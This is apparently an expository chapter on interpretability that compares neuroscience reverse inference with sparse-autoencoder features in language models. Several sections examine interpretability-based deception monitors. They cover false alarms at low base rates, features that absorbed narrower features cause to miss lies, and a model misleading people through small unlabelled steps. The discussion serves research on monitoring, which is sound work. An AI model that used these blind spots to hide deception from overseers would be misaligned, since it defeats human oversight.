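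Researchers get better results from the pattern of activity across the whole brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe one classifier that identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with more than 80% accuracy. Another chose among 26 comparisons and was right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. They caution that high accuracy is much easier to reach when there are only a few candidates. Recognizing the task is also easier than recognizing the mental functions it uses.

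In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) tried to infer mental functions from brain activation. They labeled 196 experimental conditions from 30 studies with terms from a cognitive ontology, trained a classifier on most of the studies, and tested it on the rest. It predicted nearly all the terms well. However, most of the terms described what people saw, heard or did, such as "faces", "human voice" and "right hand", because too few of the studies shared any higher-level terms.

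In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022) used more than 50,000 brain maps and about 100 concepts. For maps from an unseen study, their model's top ten predictions included 66% of the relevant concepts, compared with about 10% for ten random picks. This is a success for large-scale reverse inference, but the model did worse on abstract functions and could not detect working memory at all in the team's first experiment.

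Menuet and colleagues also checked which parts of the brain their model relied on. It detected face recognition mostly from activity related to the right hand, because people in those experiments usually pressed a button with that hand when they recognized a face. It also confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, because most emotion experiments showed people faces. A score on new data would not reveal either problem if the new experiments used the same buttons and the same kind of pictures.

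### How a feature gets its label

Researchers can test a language model on as many texts as they like, but with millions of features to label, they usually leave the labelling to another language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
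2. Give these passages to a second language model and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Collect 100 other passages: 50 on which the feature is active, at various strengths, and 50 random passages on which it is not.
4. Give the description to another copy of the second model and ask it to predict which of the 100 passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5. Other versions of the test require more detailed predictions. In the "fuzzing" version, the scoring model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the feature is active on those words. In the oldest version, from Bills and colleagues in 2023, it predicts the strength of the activation on every token. This is much harder, and Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, had descriptions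 that scored 0.8 or more. They add that a high score can partly reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns.

The description is based on a feature's strongest activations, so it reflects what those have in common. A feature labelled "deception" might be strongly active on 15 stories about con artists and weakly active on thousands of passages about card games, diplomacy and surprise parties. Step 3 partly corrects for this by including weaker activations.

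The test still leaves two gaps for anyone who wants to use the feature to monitor for deception. If one passage in 1,000 involves deception, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one, so the test will rarely reveal deception that the feature misses. The scoring model is also given only the text, and because a good lie reads just like a true statement, the model can recognize a passage about lying but usually can't tell whether the writer was lying.

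### When a firing feature means a lie

A monitor's usefulness depends on how often the feature fires when the model lies and how often it fires when the model doesn't. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is a lie, and that a "deception" feature fires on 60% of lies and 3% of other responses. (These figures are invented.) In 100,000 responses we would expect:

| | Lies | Other responses | All responses |
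|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 2,997 | 3,057 |
| Feature does not fire | 40 | 96,903 | 96,943 |

The feature is far more selective than Broca's area. Its Bayes factor is 20, which by the usual convention makes its firing strong evidence of a lie. But lies are so rare that only 60 of the 3,057 responses on which it fires, about 2%, are lies.

Someone who read only the top examples could miss this. The 15 strongest activations might all occur on lies, making the label "deception" look perfect, even if nearly all of the other 3,042 were false alarms. A developer could count only strong activations, which would reduce the false alarms but probably miss more lies. For the feature to still catch 60% of lies with half of its alarms correct, it would have to fire on only 0.06% of the responses that aren't lies, one-fiftieth of the original rate.

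A feature like this could still help a reviewer decide which responses to check. Reading only the 3,057 flagged responses would uncover 60% of the lies in 3% of the text. The feature would also be more informative where lies are more common. If 1 response in 10 were a lie and the two rates stayed the same, an alarm would be correct 69% of the time. This is the restricted kind of inference that Poldrack and Yarkoni allow, and it has the same weakness, because the rates may change with the setting. Where there are many temptations to lie, honest answers may mention secrets and tricks more often, which could also activate the feature more often.

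Developers therefore need to measure both rates in the setting where they will use the monitor, because even a very high label score does not determine either rate.

### Label scores from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a network has to have learned anything for its features to get good labels. They took the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), and replaced the parameters with random ones. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token, and in another they randomized those too. They also used copies of the models from before any training.

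None of these networks can predict text. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all of them, picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, label the features and score the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

In a further control, the trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared, so the input for "coffee" was different every time. The label scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score so well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, which lets an autoencoder find a feature for that word. A label such as "the word 'however'" is easy to write and to use for predicting activations, even if the network does nothing useful with the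 word.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse: they kept a trained network, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one baseline they fixed all the directions $d_i$ at random values. In a milder one, they let each direction move, but no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In another, they fixed at random the weights $w_i$, which determine when each feature is active. According to their summary, these baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders:

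| Test | Random baseline | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing test, for example, involved changing features so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

These results look worse for sparse autoencoders than they are, because the mild baseline is not very random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.02 (where 1 means the same direction). A direction that can turn 37 degrees towards a target can reach a similarity of 0.6, so it can learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62.

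For labels, the most relevant baseline is the one with random $w_i$, because a label describes when a feature is active. Only about 30% of the features in that baseline scored above 0.7, while ordinary features averaged 0.90. Label scores can therefore distinguish learned patterns of activity from random ones. But given the results from Heap and colleagues, they can't establish whether the network learned the pattern or the autoencoder found it in the text.

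Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance, comparable to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If a model has a direction for its own lies but rarely lies, an autoencoder could easily miss that direction.

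### The coffee feature and the coffin

Averages over many features don't show how a particular label goes wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt looked at individual features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using a public dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

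One feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee". It is active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff", which they share. Steering supported this explanation. When asked to continue a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", the model wrote about a coffin. With strong steering against the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. The model could still write about burial, but it avoided the word that begins with "coff".

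Coffee comes up much more often than coffins in ordinary text, so the passages the label was based on may well have been only about coffee. The label would then summarize the top examples accurately but be a poor guide to what activates the feature. Ronge and colleagues found similar cases. A feature labelled for the word "Morocco" is active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture.

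The most extreme case is a feature labelled for discussions of climate change, which is active on more than 96% of all tokens. Even if it is active every time the text is about climate change, its Bayes factor is only about 1.03, so its activation is almost no evidence that the text is about climate change. Its strongest activations might still occur on text about climate change, which would explain the label. A monitor that used only those activations could do better, but the label doesn't include a threshold for them.

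Labels also failed to distinguish between features. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, cafés or drinks. The team wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and checked whether each feature responded most to its own set. The features did not show this pattern. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

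Ronge and colleagues show with these examples that serious mistakes are easy to find in a public dictionary with standard labels, but they do not estimate what share of labels are wrong.

### Features that pass stricter tests

Other labels in the same study matched their features' behavior well. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on their equivalents in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from ones about quantum physics or beetles to ones about cappuccino. Steering with it changed the model's stated favorite drink from a margarita to coffee. A more abstract feature, for regret, mourning and sadness, was also active on words that fit its label, and steering with it made the model's stories sadder.

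Results like these are the best answer to the concern that the random controls raise. A feature for the letters "coff" would not respond to the Japanese word for coffee, and nothing in a network with entirely random parameters would make it respond to the English and Japanese words in the same way. The coffee feature in layer 18 therefore seems to reflect something Llama learned, regardless of a random network's average label score.

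Heap and colleagues agree that some features of trained networks clearly come from learned computation. They also found that how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features stood for more abstract things. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

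So the average result for a set of labels does not show whether any particular label is correct. Researchers have to test the feature they intend to use, on texts chosen to expose a wrong label, such as a sentence about a coffin.

Even the successful coffee feature has not passed every test a monitor would need. Ronge and colleagues tried it on a small set of sentences and could not run it on a large body of text, so they don't report how often it fires on unrelated text. Anyone with enough computing power could measure this, because it is easy to tell which texts mention coffee. To measure the same rate for a deception feature, researchers must first determine which of the model's responses are lies, which they can do by, for instance, giving the model a secret role in a game.

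## Should concepts be found in the system or brought to it?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a lie before they can measure how often a feature fires on lies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki calls this approach "outside-in" because it starts from a human category and looks for something inside the system that corresponds to it. He thinks it has held neuroscience back, and he prefers to work "inside-out", starting from activity in the brain and asking what it does.

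In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) argues that neuroscientists took terms such as attention, volition and memory from philosophy and folk psychology and assumed that each one names a real thing with its own mechanism in the brain. Explanations that use these terms also tend to be circular. For example, we say that people remember because they have memory, but our evidence that they have memory is that they remember.

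His example is greed, which has the same problem as the phrenologist's search for veneration. Even if a scan shows that some regions become more active when people behave greedily, a colleague can say the task measured stinginess or selfishness, and the scan won't show which label is right. Gessell would stop looking for the true categories, but Buzsáki wants neuroscientists to derive new ones from the brain.

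### Fifty years of looking for the meaning of theta

Theta is a regular rhythm in the electrical activity of the hippocampus. Endre Grastyán, Buzsáki's mentor, recorded it in cats and linked it to the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Others linked it to attention, perception or working memory. Then Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, said that theta accompanies voluntary movement. Buzsáki tried to refute him by looking for theta in motionless animals, but critics always replied that the animals were planning to move.

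After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no agreed term for the behaviour that goes with the theta rhythm. Buzsáki noticed that most of the proposals involve preparing for something, and that theta is absent when animals eat, groom or sleep deeply. He suggests that the rhythm may put neurons into a state in which they can carry out many different computations, rather than stand for any particular behaviour.

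He also proposes a way to measure how good a description is. Researchers would record many neurons at once and predict when one of them fires, first from a behaviour they have named, such as the animal's position, and then from the activity of the other neurons. If the other neurons predict the firing much better, "position" leaves something out, and the difference in accuracy shows how much.

Buzsáki's later work on "place cells", hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, gives an example of an inside-out finding. In an experiment that he describes in Scientific American's *How the Brain 'Constructs' the Outside World*, rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze to find water, and ran in a wheel for 15 seconds before each trip. A rat in a wheel stays in one place, so a few place cells should have fired the whole time. None of the hundreds of recorded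 neurons fired continuously. Many fired briefly, one after another, in a sequence that depended on which arm the rat would choose next. Buzsáki concludes that the same cells could be called place cells, memory cells or planning cells.

### Can anyone start from the brain alone?

Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, agree that a lot of research linking brain and behaviour is bad, but they reject Buzsáki's remedy. They say he is attacking folk psychology, which good researchers have already moved beyond. People who study how the brain understands speech look for syllables, phonemes and smaller units of sound, not just "language", and evidence from child development, brain injury and comparisons between languages supports these units.

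They also doubt that anyone can interpret neural data without some idea of what the neurons are for. Barn owls can locate a sound in the dark. In one part of the owl's brain, neurons receive signals along axons of systematically different lengths. A longer axon delays a signal, which can compensate for a sound reaching one ear before the other. Someone who didn't know that owls can locate sounds would have had little reason to measure the axons or to see why their lengths matter.

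Complete knowledge of the hardware doesn't solve the problem. Researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Poeppel and Adolfi quote the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying that the map "by itself has not explained anything". They also cite Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers fully understood. The results did not reveal how the chip processed information.

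Poeppel and Adolfi find that even Buzsáki relies on psychology when he describes sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, as a search through stored items from the past to predict possible futures. They call this an "implementation sandwich", with a layer of neuroscience between two layers of psychology.

The wheel experiment also supports them. "These cells represent places" is an outside-in hypothesis precise enough to make a prediction that turned out to be false. The theta debate went badly because "voluntary movement" had become so flexible that a motionless rat could count as moving voluntarily. Researchers may have to bring concepts to the brain, but they can choose concepts that the data could prove wrong.

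### Rebuilding the categories from 18,155 papers

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, tried to redraw the categories themselves. They collected 18,155 brain-imaging papers, recorded which of 118 brain structures each paper reported as active, and searched the text for 1,683 mental terms. For each term $t$ and structure $s$, they computed the pointwise mutual information:

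$$\text{PMI}(t, s) = \log \frac{P(t, s)}{P(t)\,P(s)}$$

Here $P(t, s)$ is the share of papers that contain both the term $t$ and the structure $s$. The value is zero if the two are unrelated, and high if they appear together more often than chance would predict, even if both are rare. Beam and colleagues then used an algorithm to group structures with similar terms into circuits. They assigned each circuit the terms most consistently associated with it, choosing the number of terms that gave the best predictions.

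The version with six domains has memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Emotion is not a separate domain because its terms are spread over others, such as memory and reward. "Manipulation" combines perceiving a stimulus with responding to it, two processes that psychologists have long kept apart.

Beam and colleagues compared these domains with the Research Domain Criteria, a framework that experts drew up for the US National Institute of Mental Health, and with the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. In papers set aside for testing, brain activity predicted the terms of the new domains better than those of either expert framework. This test favored the new domains, because Beam and colleagues had chosen the terms partly for how well they predicted brain activity. On another test, which measured how closely individual papers resembled the typical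 pattern for their domain, the new domains and the Research Domain Criteria both scored higher than the DSM.

The method still depended on human choices at every stage. The 1,683 terms came from existing lists, including the Research Domain Criteria, so the method could regroup psychologists' words but not add a category nobody had named. The researchers also chose the number of domains, and they say no number is best. With eight domains, memory splits in two and an emotion domain appears, centred on the amygdala. Whether emotion counts as a basic category therefore depends on how many domains the researchers choose.

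The papers reflect what psychologists had looked for. But the brain data still made a difference, since the result was closer to both expert frameworks when Beam and colleagues rebuilt the domains from the terms alone, without the brain data. Quah, Jo and colleagues ran a later test with 84 maps of brain activity in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, but they selected the 37 training maps to balance the expert categories they were testing.

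### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Probes and concept vectors are outside-in tools, because they start from a concept that researchers have chosen. Dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, also depends on human choices, although it looks inside-out. These choices include the sparsity penalty and the training text, which affects which directions are common enough to be included in the dictionary. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly missed rare directions, so a dictionary trained on recipes would probably contain little about fraud. The labels then describe the features in existing human words, much as Beam and colleagues' terms did.

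Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each autoencoder design rests on an assumption about how examples of a concept are arranged in the space of activations. In the standard design, a feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.

Suppose a network encodes temperature along one direction, with "cold" near 0, "warm" near 5 and "hot" near 10. A feature that switches on above 7 picks out "hot", and one that switches on above 3 picks out "warm" and "hot" together. No single boundary picks out "warm" alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, state the general condition. Let $C$ be the examples of a concept and $D$ all the other examples. For finite sets of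 examples, one standard feature can separate them if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \text{Conv}(D) = \varnothing$$

where $\text{Conv}$ is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. "Warm" fails this test because it lies between "cold" and "hot". Two features could isolate it jointly, if one were active above 3 and the other below 7. But researchers usually label features one at a time, and neither of these would get the label "warm".

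Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to features that captured more of a cluster and fewer points outside it. With the standard design, the best feature scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the other points, and at most 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary could not separate.

Another popular design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, which assumes that all concepts are equally complex. Hindupur and colleagues built five concepts that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could account for 80% of a concept's variance only when it had more active features than the concept had dimensions.

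They also built a new autoencoder, SpaDE, whose features respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both clusters, and its features matched parts of speech in a small language model and objects in a vision model better than those of the other designs. But SpaDE is built on its own assumption that examples of a concept lie close together. They also designed the artificial clusters to be difficult, so the scores don't indicate how many concepts the standard design misses in a large language model.

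Some real concepts have awkward shapes. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a follow-up from 2026, distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to capture such a shape. The dictionary can use a few directions that together span the plane of the circle, or points spaced around the circle. Both describe the same circle, but the points might get labels such as "Tuesday", while the directions might have no obvious name.

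Researchers can also reach different answers depending on whether they start from a concept or from a feature. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one feature is active on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. A researcher looking for "tiger" would find this feature and might label it "tiger". A researcher who started from the feature would see the cars too, and would either call the feature a mixture of two concepts or look for something that tigers and cars have in common.

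### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Othello gives researchers a rare chance to check a human vocabulary against a network's own, because they know the exact state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "C5", with no rules or description of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

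Li and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The team concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe and changed the categories. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their best results across the layers were:

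| Type of probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains why the first probe failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. Then the colour of the disc is

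$$c = m \times t$$

with 1 for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ in any proportion, but it can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour if the network stores the two separately. It can still recognize empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognized all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found.

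"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than "black" and "white". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network alternates between predicting Black's moves and White's, and that judging whether a move is legal only requires knowing which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. A spectator has more reason to think in terms of colour.

Nanda and colleagues then used steering to test whether the model computes with these categories. They added the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without steering. Some of the model's attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier moves, attended only to one player's moves, which is further evidence for "mine" and "yours"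 that doesn't depend on the steering results.

An autoencoder can find these categories too. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports features for "e-2 is own piece" and "f-1 is opponent's piece". This is encouraging for the inside-out method, although the researchers already knew about Nanda and colleagues' result when they interpreted the features.

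The nonlinear probe recovered "black" and "white" with 98.7% accuracy from a network that organizes the board in another way, because the probe could do the conversion itself. A deception probe could likewise be very accurate while the model computes with different categories. The linear probe was more informative because it was too simple to do the conversion, so its failure revealed the mismatch and gave researchers a reason to try other categories.

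Even the better vocabulary doesn't describe everything the network does. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules when few squares are left. They also found, unexpectedly, that it represents which discs have just changed colour.

### Does everything in a network have a name?

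The Othello results support the claim that networks represent some of the things they compute with as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* goes much further, holding that a network's whole computation consists of such directions and that each one has a meaning a person could understand on its own. If that were true, developers could in principle list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones.

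Some researchers who work on sparse autoencoders accept the modest claim and doubt the strong one. One of their examples is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a number to count the repetitions. The number has a clear role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a similar counter, the passages that activated it most might have nothing in common, and a labelling procedure based on them would fail. Researchers would have a better chance of identifying the counter by changing its value and checking whether the model stopped a step early.

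A feature's meaning may also depend on how the rest of the network uses it. In small language models, some features seem to carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "is" and "are". Yet the passages that most strongly activate these features suggest a more specific meaning. A label based on those passages would fit them but miss what the feature does in ordinary sentences.

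A system can also act on knowledge that no single feature contains. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because the search led to better positions, even if no direction in its network's activations represents that reason. Similarly, a language model could mislead people through many small steps, none of which would be correctly labeled "deception". Checking a list of features would not reveal this, even if every label were accurate.

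These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not how much of a real model's computation lacks a readable feature. They also don't count against using features to find particular examples of worrying behaviour.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A concept with no name can still be useful to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero rather than taking them from chess books. They computed directions that separated AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred from its activations for lines it had considered and rejected. They then kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human play.

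Four grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The sample is very small, and practice with unusual positions may explain part of the improvement, but the study is some evidence that people can learn a network's concepts from examples before anyone has words for them. The researchers could also test this without a label, by checking whether the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero.

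## Do dictionary features have a natural level of detail?

Researchers who look for concepts inside a network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, have to decide how broad each concept should be. Cognitive scientists face the same choice when they decide whether to treat two abilities as one, which they call lumping, or as separate, which they call splitting.

Lumpers and splitters disagree, for instance, about word-finding and memory, which were both impaired in the people with amnesia. Piai and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of the reverse case, people with primary progressive aphasia, a disorder in which language gradually breaks down. They did worse than healthy people on tests of memory for events, even when the tests used pictures instead of words. Electrical recordings also suggest a link, because both kinds of retrieval come with similar changes in the brain's rhythms.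 A lumper could conclude that people use a single retrieval ability for both words and events, while a splitter could reply that the disorder still harms language more than memory.

More data may not settle whether two tasks share a mechanism. Brain scans might show that both tasks use the same regions, while electrical recordings show that those regions respond differently in each task. The answer then depends on how much detail the description includes, and Piai and colleagues see no uniquely correct amount. When they asked the audience at a 2024 workshop which level of detail should decide the question, audience members disagreed with one another.

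Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to make a similar choice when setting the size of the dictionary.

### From one base64 feature to many

Feature splitting occurs when researchers train a larger dictionary and several narrower features replace a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues about base64, a code that turns computer files into long strings of letters and digits.

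Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one that was active throughout base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

At least one of these divisions matters for prediction. The model's tokenizer combines neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token never follows another. The digit feature therefore lowers the probability that the next token is a digit.

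Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough dictionary might reveal the model's "true features", which smaller dictionaries merge. If so, splitting features into narrower ones brings researchers closer to the categories that the model uses. But the narrower features could also be combinations of a few basic ones, and the sparsity penalty could lead larger dictionaries to list these combinations separately. In that case, a larger dictionary could take researchers further from the model's categories.

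### Six parts or nine combinations

Leask and colleagues explain the second possibility with an example from Lewis Smith, who doubts the strong feature hypothesis. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour (red, green and blue) and three for shape (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with nine can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

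Both dictionaries rebuild every activation, but the larger one needs only one active feature per shape instead of two, so it has a lower sparsity penalty and training favours it. The difference in size grows quickly with more properties. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a dictionary needs 30 features to represent each property separately and 1,000 to represent every combination.

All nine labels in the larger dictionary would be accurate, and they would pass any test of when each feature is active. But someone who read them would not learn that the network represents the blue of a square and the blue of a triangle in the same way, and might even conclude that it had never learned "blue".

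### Why the "starts with S" feature misses "short"

A larger dictionary can also keep a general feature that fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered this using a task with easily checked answers. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the features that best matched each probe.

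One feature in layer 3 was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A different feature, for the word "short" itself, was active instead. The model could spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the "short" feature was supplying the "starts with S" information in place of the general one. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as strongly active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

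They call this feature absorption: a general feature fails to activate where a more specific feature has taken over its role. The sparsity penalty explains why it happens. Let $(1, 0)$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". The activation for "sit" is then $(1, 0)$, leaving out whatever is specific to "sit", and the activation for "short" is $(1, 1)$. A dictionary can rebuild "short" from two features of length one:

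$$(1, 1) = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0, 1), \qquad \text{penalty} = 1 + 1 = 2$$

It can also use a single merged feature of length one:

$$(1, 1) = \sqrt{2} \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{penalty} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Both versions are exact, so training favours the merged feature. The dictionary still needs the general feature for "sit" and other words, but that feature now has to be inactive on "short". For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$, the following strengths achieve this:

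$$f_{\text{S}} = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_{\text{short}} = \max(0,\; \sqrt{2}\, x_2)$$

The general feature has strength 1 on "sit" and 0 on "short", while the merged feature has strength 0 on "sit" and $\sqrt{2}$ on "short". The general feature's weights include the exception, but nobody who reads the feature's strongest examples will see it.

The merged feature works only because "short" always starts with S. If the direction $(0, 1)$ sometimes appeared alone, the merged feature would add some "starts with S" where it didn't belong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one appeared only together with another. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites a theory by Dorrell that explains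 both splitting and absorption by the same kind of penalty.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably misses many milder cases.

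Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. Another dictionary had one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two features, because the division follows a recognizable rule. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a feature that looks general but misses particular words.

### Exceptions to a "deception" label

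Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and narrower features for phishing emails, forged signatures and insider trading. If the model represents all three as kinds of deception, training favours moving the deception direction into the narrower features. The general feature could then be active on most lies but inactive on a phishing email.

The usual label score would rarely reveal this gap, because few of its random passages would be phishing emails.

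A monitor for deception would therefore miss lies that a narrower feature in the dictionary covers. The hypothetical feature that fired on 60% of lies might miss the other 40% for this reason. A larger dictionary could make the monitor miss more lies by adding narrower features that take over more cases. Developers could watch all the relevant features together, but they would have to find them first. Chanin and colleagues found the "short" feature because they knew the first letter of every word, and few collections of a model's lies are so easy to label.

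When a "deception" feature is inactive during a fraud, the model may still be representing deception. With "short", the probe and the switching-off experiment showed that Gemma used the "starts with S" direction, so the gap was in the dictionary, not the model. Researchers could check this similarly by training a probe on other kinds of deception and testing it on fraud. If the probe's direction is present, and removing it changes what the model does, the dictionary has probably absorbed that direction. If not, the model may handle fraud in some other way, in which case the broad label "deception" would be wrong about the model too.

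### Looking for canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2 Small, for which they trained eight dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered. The similarity between feature directions in the two dictionaries predicted the result well, so the researchers sorted the features using a similarity threshold of 0.7.

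Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary therefore missed some information, as well as describing other information more coarsely.

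"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features can be broken into smaller ones by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder reconstructs each direction from a few of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein combined features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby combined features including sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

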